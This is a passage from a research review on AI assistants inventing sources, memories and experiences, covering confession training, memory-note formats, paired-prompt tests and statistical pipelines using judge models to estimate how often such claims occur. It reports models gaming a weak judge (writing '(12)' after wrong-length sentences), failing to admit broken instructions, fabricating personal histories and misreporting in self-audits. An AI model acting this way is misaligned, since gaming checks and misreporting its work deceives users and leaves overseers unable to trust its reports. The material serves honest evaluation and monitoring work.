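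In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had broken instructions half the time, for example, it would have failed to admit about one violation in eleven.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model wouldn't simply learn to deceive the second judge too. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Tricking the judge earns more reward on average. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, so an honest report may convince the judge far more than 50% of the time and earn more reward than another trick would. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths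 for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The same weak judge scored the model's reports, yet they became more honest during training.

The main difficulty with invented sources is that the model may not notice them. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion or from a model not realising it had made a mistake, and "people tell me" is easy to write without thinking of it as a factual claim. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer honestly about what the developer asks but omit problems nobody thought to ask about. A developer could help by having the model answer a specific question in its report, such as "Which statements in your reply claim knowledge of other users, and what in the context supports each one?" This should be easier than predicting behaviour across many conversations because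 it concerns one visible reply.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a simpler kind of training. The researchers had GPT-4.1 generate 385 factual questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asks whether the previous response was true, and the assistant always answers honestly. Because half the answers are correct, the model can't do well by always saying its answer was false. A developer could adapt this to claims about sources by having the user ask "Did you have a record of that?" and including a real record in half the contexts.

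The nurse has already read the sentence by the time the model writes its confession. Confessions could help her only if the software held back each reply until the model had reported on it, which would make every reply slower and more expensive.

### Telling the model what is in its context

The easiest correction, which requires no training, is to state in the model's context what it can access. No published study seems to have tested this, but Diep tried something similar by adding one sentence to the neurosurgeon's instructions.

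| Change to the neurosurgeon's instructions | Replies that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" added | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" added | 66.6% |

A general appeal to honesty did very little, while a sentence about the exact issue nearly tripled the rate. That supports writing "You cannot see other users' chats" rather than "Be honest". Twelve of the sixteen models improved by more than 10 points, but the change ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5, so a business would need to test the sentence on the model it uses.

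### Notes that keep who said what

Memory notes can be wrong, as when Claudius recorded an invented meeting. *MemGuard* (2026) lists two kinds of error: entries the memory system made up and inferences it stored as facts. In an example of the second, a remark about how someone has been lately becomes the note "User has anxiety disorder."

Memory systems shorten what they store, and words like "reportedly" are easy to cut. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether a different format would protect them. Suppose that in November the nurse mentioned a colleague's rumour that her ward would close in spring. An ordinary note might read "Ward will close in spring (colleague's rumour, unconfirmed)". In Kwon's format, the same note would have labelled fields:

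- CLAIM: the ward will close in spring
- SOURCE: a colleague
- CERTAINTY: rumor
- AS_OF: November 2026

Kwon wrote 60 claims in both forms, mixed each with the same unrelated notes, and had a model compress them to a tight word limit. The same model then judged whether the stored result stated the claim as fact, kept it qualified, or omitted it, without being told which form the note had used. Each model judged its own output, but Kwon also labelled 50 results by hand and agreed with the models on 86% of them. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running the test, and found almost the same difference on Haiku, 28.6% against 13.1%.

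Labels helped on both models, and the extra words weren't the reason. When Kwon padded the bracketed notes until they were longer than the labelled ones, they still kept no more of the qualifications. Writing the qualification as a full sentence helped a lot on Haiku but not at all on Sonnet. The labelled format did worse when sources disagreed, because it has only one slot for a source. If the colleague says that the ward will close and the manager says it won't, the note needs two slots.

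Even with labels, the qualification disappeared in about 70% of Haiku's cases, often because the model dropped the claim altogether. Dropping a claim is safer than storing it as fact. An assistant that has kept only "Ward will close in spring" may tell the nurse in March, "You told me your ward is closing," and she might resign sooner because of it, whereas an assistant that has lost the rumour will not mention the ward. At a limit of 25 words for eight notes, Haiku stored 11% of the labelled claims as bare fact, compared with 28% of the bracketed ones. Looser limits would probably help most, since Kwon found little difference between the formats when the model had plenty of room.

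### Side effects

Training a model not to invent sources could easily teach it to deny having access to real ones. If every training example without a record ends in "I can't see other customers' feedback", the model may learn to say this even when it can see the feedback. The boot shop's developer could add an example in which the 85 forms are in the context, the customer asks whether there is any feedback, and the denial is the rejected reply.

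Training is also likely to produce stock disclaimers, especially if the developer rewards the disclaimer itself. Diep counted a reply as acknowledging AI identity even if it then carried on in character. That suited Diep's purpose, but a model trained to maximise the score could write "As an AI language model" and then claim to have done a surgical residency. Rewarding the absence of the false claim avoids this. To check whether training has worked, a developer can compare the model's claims before and after, using a judge model to label them as *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) does for claims to a personal history.

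Replies may also become colder. Some people comparing Cheng and colleagues' models preferred the original because it was "friendly" or "engaging", though others found it "too friendly". The new model also scored worse on the part of the benchmark that tests casual conversation, where the favoured answers often begin with something like "Sure, I can help with that!" An assistant can be warm without claiming experience, for example by saying "That sounds exhausting". If both replies in a training pair are equally warm, the pair doesn't train the model to be colder.

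The side effect developers are most likely to miss is that the model drops the phrase but keeps the unfounded confidence. The nurse's assistant might learn to write "Most people end up glad they left." A judge looking for "tell me" would record an improvement, because the assistant no longer claims to have heard from anyone, but it still has no evidence for "most". The nurse may trust this version more, because it sounds like an established fact. The boot example avoids the problem only because "they can rub" is a modest claim that holds for almost any stiff leather boot. If both replies had said "they rub for most people", the first pair would have taught the model to hide that it has no source.

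To prevent this, the preferred reply in some pairs should weaken the claim as well as remove the source, as in "Some people who leave are relieved, and others miss the work." The developer should also score the false source and the overly strong claim separately, because a model can correct one and keep the other. Diep's neurosurgeon, for example, was suitably cautious about the limits of its knowledge but invented a six-year residency in the same conversation.

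## Detecting the claims at scale

A developer that has trained its model not to invent sources needs to find out how often the model still invents them. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's account of itself is a poor guide, so the developer has to count the claims in real replies. A popular assistant writes far more replies than people could read.

Searching for suspicious phrases isn't enough, because the same sentence can be honest or invented depending on what was in the assistant's context. If the hospital's staff assistant tells the nurse, "Two other people on your ward have asked for that week off," someone who reads only the reply can't tell whether the assistant could see the ward's leave calendar or made up the two colleagues.

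### What to record about each claim

Whoever labels the replies, whether a person or a judge model, should record four things about each self-location claim:

- **Claimed source:** what the assistant says or implies it has, such as a past chat, knowledge of its users or an experience of its own.
- **Available source:** what the context contained that could support the claim, such as a memory note, a file, a tool's log or a business's data.
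- **Sincere or performative:** whether the assistant offers the claim as fact or as part of a story that the user has knowingly entered.
- **Possible influence:** whether the claim could change what the user believes or does.

A claim is unsupported when the claimed source is not available. If the assistant denies having a source that is available, the claim counts as a false denial.

| Reply | In the context | Claimed source | Available source | Sincere? | Could it influence the user? | Label |
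|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two other people on your ward have asked for that week off." | A leave calendar with two requests | Colleagues' requests | The calendar | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| The same sentence | Nothing about leave | Colleagues' requests | None | Yes | Yes | Unsupported |
| "I can't see anyone's leave requests." | A leave calendar with two requests | None, and it denies access | The calendar | Yes | Yes | False denial |
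| "I made this on Sunday and it needed more salt." | A recipe the user pasted in | Its own cooking | None | Yes | Slightly | Unsupported |
| "I sailed with forty men and came home with six." | A request for a sea captain's tale | The captain's voyage | None | No | No | Performative, so not an error |

The source has to support the details as well. A calendar with one request in it doesn't support a sentence about two.

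*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) applied a similar scheme to a different problem, assistants inventing facts about the user. A judge model received the three facts the user had revealed and sorted each claim about the user into one of four groups: claims that restated a fact, extended it by one common-sense step, rested on a stereotype, or had no basis.

Two of their rules would carry over well. The judge labeled claims without considering whether they happened to be true, so a lucky guess still counted as unsupported. It also didn't treat the user's request as evidence, so a nurse's question "What do your other users say?" would not support a claim about other users.

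### From a phrase filter to an estimate

In a practical pipeline, a program searches the replies for phrases that suggest these claims, a judge model labels a sample in context, people check some of the judge's labels, and the developer works out how common the claims are overall.

The phrase filter takes almost no compute, but its word list involves a trade-off. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, drew 1,000 ChatGPT replies at random from a public collection and then another 1,000 that contained common words such as "I", "you" and "we". A filter that uses such common words catches most claims of experience, but also many harmless replies. A narrower list, with phrases like "tell me" and "I've seen", leaves fewer replies to check but misses claims such as "This comes up a lot".

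If the developer never looks at what the filter discards, the developer will count only the wordings they thought of. A model that had learned to avoid those wordings would then appear to have stopped inventing sources. The solution is to sample both the replies the filter keeps and those it discards, using the filter to decide how heavily to sample each group.

Suppose a million replies include 2,000 with an unsupported claim. The filter picks out 50,000 replies, which contain 1,600 of the claims, and the other 950,000 contain 400. The developer labels 5,000 replies from each group and finds about 160 claims in the filtered group and 2 in the rest. Each labelled reply stands for 10 replies in the filtered group and 190 in the other, so the estimate is

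160 × 10 + 2 × 190 = 1,980

The two claims from the discarded replies are weak evidence on their own, because a count that small is compatible with anywhere from about 50 to 1,400 claims in that group. Still, the typical error in the estimated total is about 300, compared with about 450 for 10,000 replies drawn at random.

Pinterest uses the same principle to measure how much of what its users see breaks its content policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives posts with higher risk scores a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this by weighting each selected post by one divided by that chance. The risk score never counts as a label. The system has run daily for over a year, and the researchers report that labelling with a language model costs less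 than a tenth as much as the earlier human-only process.

For claims about sources, the judge model needs everything the assistant could read, including memory notes, files, tool results and the business's instructions. It helps if the judge quotes both the words that claim a source and the record that supports them, because a person can check two quotations much faster than a long chat. Human checkers should label the reply before they see the judge's answer. Pinterest starts using a new measurement only after the model's results come close enough to the majority view of three human labellers, and keeps checking afterwards.

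### A million replies

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when the claim is rare. Suppose a judge labels a million replies, of which 2,000 (0.2%) contain an unsupported claim. If its sensitivity, the share of real claims it catches, is 90%, it catches 1,800. If its specificity, the share of other replies it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,000 replies, or 9,980. Only about 15% of its 11,780 flags are correct.

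The developer could pass those 11,780 replies to a checking judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If the two judges' errors are independent, the checking judge keeps 1,710 of the real claims and about 200 of the false alarms, so about 90% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the two judges together miss 290 real claims, compared with 200 for the screening judge alone.

Independent errors are a lot to hope for. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards the other. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.391 between two models' errors. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent judges they are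 worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong.

Similarly, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Using models from different families or different prompt styles did not get rid of the shared errors.

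Applying Kohli's correlation to the million replies changes the outcome drastically. The share of harmless replies that both judges flag would be

0.01 × 0.02 + 0.391 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0056

This is 28 times as many as with independent errors.

| Who has flagged the reply | Real claims | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening judge | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
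| Both judges, with independent errors | 1,710 | About 200 | 90% |
| Both judges, with errors correlated at 0.391 | About 1,760 | About 5,640 | 24% |

Kohli's task was hard enough that the models were wrong about a third of the time, so the correlation may be quite different for a more accurate judge. A developer should measure it before relying on the 90% figure.

A better checker would fail for different reasons. Ordinary software can confirm from the logs that memory was off, the user uploaded nothing and no tool ran. A judge model then has to decide only whether the reply claims a source, so it can't wrongly conclude that one was available. People can review the remaining flags.

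### Recovering the true rate

A developer that only wants to know how common the claims are doesn't have to identify every one. Let *θ* be the true share of replies with an unsupported claim, *q* the judge's sensitivity and *s* its specificity. The share of replies that the judge flags is

*p* = *qθ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *θ*)

because it flags *q* of the replies that contain a claim and 1 − *s* of those that don't. Solving for *θ* gives

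*θ* = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*q* + *s* − 1)

The screening judge flagged 11,780 replies in a million, so *p* is 0.01178, and the formula gives 0.00178/0.89, or 0.2%, which is correct. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *q* and *s* from replies that people have labelled. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings, applies the formula and also resamples the human-labelled data to show how uncertain the corrected figures are.

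That uncertainty can be very large for a rare claim. If the judge's specificity were 98.9%, the same 11,780 flags would imply a true rate of about 0.09%, and at 99.1%, a rate of 0.31%. At 98.8%, the formula gives a negative number. People would have to label about 38,000 harmless replies to measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Checking only the flagged replies takes much less work. If people label 1,000 of the 11,780 flagged replies and find 153 real claims, then about 1,800 of the flagged replies contain real claims, give or take 260. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity, the 90% of real claims it catches, gives a total of about 2,000, give or take 290. The developer still has to know the sensitivity, which is harder to measure because it depends on the claims the judge missed. The developer can estimate it by planting invented claims in ordinary replies and counting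 how many the judge catches, though real claims may be subtler than the invented ones.

Dobi and colleagues point out that false alarms matter more than missed cases when a violation is rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts produces about as many false alarms as real detections. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until people have looked at the posts behind it.

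*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using the same judge error rates to compare two models. Suppose a new version of an assistant invents sources exactly as often as the old one, in 0.2% of replies, but writes more sentences like "people often find this hard". The judge wrongly flags some of these, so its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. If the developer corrects the new figure with the old error rates, it gets 0.42% and wrongly concludes that the problem has doubled. To measure the judge's error rates correctly, the developer needs fresh human labels for each model.

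Sometimes the developer can defend only a range for the true rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) develops methods for this, particularly for judges whose errors may depend on one another. In the simplest case, if the developer knows only that the sensitivity is at least 80% and the specificity at least 99%, 11,780 flags are compatible with any true rate from about 0.18% to 1.47%. That range is unsatisfyingly wide, but it rules out a rate as high as one claim in every ten replies.

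### Existing measurements

No published study appears to have run such a pipeline on claims about other users. Researchers have instead measured how often chatbots describe themselves as human, and how well models follow a specification or stick to the information they have about a user.

In their 2022 study of lines that a machine could not truthfully say, discussed earlier, Gros and colleagues also tried to detect such lines automatically. One of their best classifiers caught 84% of the impossible lines in the test data, but only 41% of the lines it flagged were impossible for a machine to say truthfully. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, because a program that called every line possible would have been right 81% of the time, more often than any classifier they trained, while detecting nothing. They considered their classifiers' scores fairly low for use in a real product,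 though the models are now long out of date.

In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues went beyond single exchanges with AnthroBench, described in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They wrote 120 opening questions, such as one about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity, and adapted each to eight situations, including burnout and planning a trip. A model played the user for five turns in each of the 960 conversations. Three judge models checked the replies for 13 human-like behaviours, and two of the three had to agree. The researchers measured a fourteenth behaviour, the use of words like "I", by counting those words.

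For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test that stops after one reply would miss many of them. The behaviours also affect how people see the chatbot. The researchers had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that displayed either many or few of the behaviours. Those given the version with many rated it 4 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, compared with 3.25 for the other version.

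Of the 14 categories, "personal history" is the closest to this subject. It covers things like childhood memories and life events. Human raters agreed on it more than on any other category, with a score of 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for empathy was 0.11. However, no category covers knowledge of other users, and the judges had instructions to take statements at face value and infer nothing beyond what was explicit, so a judge that followed them would not flag "This comes up a lot".

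*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) measured invented experience directly. When users described something they had lived through and invited the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model made up a past for itself in about 40% of turns. The inventions included pets, a working-class childhood and a recent break-up. With a plain assistant prompt, the rate was still 22%. Telling the model it had no past cut the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated placebo instruction did not remove the behaviour.

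Chen's first attempt had found almost nothing. It used messages in which people sought support from the model, which gave it little reason to offer a story in return. A result near zero may therefore mean only that the test conversations were unlikely to prompt the behaviour. The 40% figure also depends on the conversations tested, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter the behaviour.

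AnthroBench and Chen's study did not need the context, because a model's claim to have had a childhood is false whatever its memory notes contain. A statement like "you told me last week" could be true if a memory note supports it, so it needs the full labelling scheme.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against its own Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 focus areas, each based on an important clause. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a seven-point scale, using a short note on what compliance meant for that prompt. A reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the more recent GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

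We can learn little from these figures about invented sources. Each focus area has fewer than three prompts on average, and a model that invents a source in one relevant reply out of 500 would invent none in three such replies 99% of the time. An evaluator would need about 1,500 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution" view and note that the scores don't reflect how common each situation is in real use. The evaluation also dates from March 2026, before OpenAI added the Spec's section on capabilities and limits.

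*The Personalization Mirage* is the largest of these studies. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, then asked for things such as a birthday gift idea, a letter of recommendation or a description of the user's home. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled 143,616 claims about the users. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims went beyond the evidence. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable.

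This evidence is indirect because the claims are about the present user, not other users or the assistant's own experience. Some of the tasks also practically require the assistant to invent details. In one, it has to describe a user's flat knowing only that she writes software, climbs rocks and owns a cat. The rate for that task was 58%, compared with 27% for the gift task. A user who asks what the assistant thinks her flat looks like knows the answer is a guess.

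Sun and colleagues also had each model audit its own replies, but the audits ranked the models badly. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate of unsupported claims by its own audit, 13%, but the highest according to the judge, 49%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, although with so few models the true value could plausibly lie between −0.90 and slightly above zero. The audits were more useful for comparing replies from the same model, and for most models they were fairly good at picking out the replies with the most unsupported claims. A developer could therefore use a model's own audit to choose which replies people should read first, but not to decide which of two models is more honest.

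### Where to find real conversations

Outside researchers mostly rely on public collections of chats. The best known is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to keep their chats. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) point out in *CompanionSim* that WildChat and similar collections contain mostly short conversations, many of them from people trying to break the model's rules, and few in which anyone seeks company or emotional support. An assistant seems most likely to invent a "people tell me" claim when someone is seeking that kind of company or support.

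Chats that people choose to share have a different bias, because people are more likely to share a chat that is funny, impressive or alarming. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* (2025) summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of conversations whose users had created public links, which the Internet Archive then preserved. About 10% of the conversations involved emotions, role-play or social interaction. Because of the sharing bias, a count of invented sources in this collection would not apply to ordinary private chats.

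A transcript alone can still be enough to identify an unsupported claim if the product is known to have no memory. The programming assistant that O'Brien and colleagues studied kept nothing between chats, so it had no basis for claiming to recall an earlier chat. Most current assistants offer memory, and a public transcript doesn't usually show whether it was on or what it supplied.

Anthis and colleagues instead simulated conversations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both sides of 2,240 chats. Each chat was designed to display one of 16 chatbot behaviours or styles, including claims to have a body or feelings. Simulated chats can't show how common a behaviour is, because the researchers decide how often to include it. But they would be useful for testing a judge, because the researchers know which behaviour they asked for and control everything in the context.

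Providers can study real conversations without staff reading most of them. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the chats, and people checked only a small number that users had submitted as feedback. The company also found feedback chats in which older models had flattered the user, gave part of each to a newer model as if it were its own conversation, and graded what it wrote next. The same method would work for invented sources. A developer could take a chat in which the assistant had written "people tell me this all the time" and see whether a new model continued the false claim or corrected it.

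Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes the methods behind an analysis of about 4.5 million chats. The pipeline ignored files, attachments and other associated data, which was reasonable for a study of what people talk about. It would need changes before it could be used to detect these claims, because a judge that couldn't see an uploaded rota might mistake an accurate remark about it for an invention.

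The human checks would also need a sample with many flagged replies. Anthropic compared Claude's labels with people's on 100 conversations and found 84% to 94% agreement, depending on the question. But if a claim occurs in 0.2% of replies, a random sample of 100 replies would have an 82% chance of containing no examples.

The judge would have to read people's memory notes and files, so a provider should run it inside its own systems and export only the labels. A label such as "unsupported, sincere, could influence the user" is enough for a count and doesn't include what the nurse wrote about her ward.

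### What outsiders can test with paired prompts

Only a provider can look up what was in the context of a user's real conversation, but outsiders can create test conversations and control how their contexts differ. A researcher could open three test accounts, save a note about resigning in the first and an unrelated note in the second, and leave the third empty. They would then start a new chat on each account and send the same message, such as "What did I tell you about my job?"

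| Note in the account's memory | Correct answer | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| She is thinking of resigning from her ward | It reports the note | "I have no memory of our earlier chats." |
| She prefers short answers | It has no record about her job | "You told me you weren't happy at work." |
| None | It has no record about her job | The same invention |

The account with the unrelated note works like Chen's placebo. If the assistant invents a memory there but not in the empty account, having any note may be enough to make it talk as though it remembers everything.

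The wording of the questions matters too. Karami and colleagues found that direct questions about a model's inner life often produced a disclaimer, so they also wrote indirect ones. The false-memory questions in *OP-Bench* can also be indirect, with openings such as "You know how I…". A test of claims about other users could avoid mentioning memory at all. The researcher would ask for advice about resigning, continue for several turns, and check whether the model said "people tell me" without being prompted.

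An outsider can't give a consumer account a real record of other customers, but many developers sell access to their models through an interface that lets the buyer write the instructions. A researcher can use it to compare replies with and without the boot shop's 85 feedback forms. "Customers tell us they can rub" should appear only when the forms are included. However, this tests the model without the memory software and instructions that the consumer product would add.

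With a consumer account, it can also be unclear which part of the product failed. Suppose the resignation note is saved, but the assistant says it has no memory of earlier chats. The model may have ignored a note in its context, or the software may never have put the note there. The nurse gets the same wrong answer either way, but retraining the model would fix only the first problem. The provider would have to check its logs to tell which one occurred.
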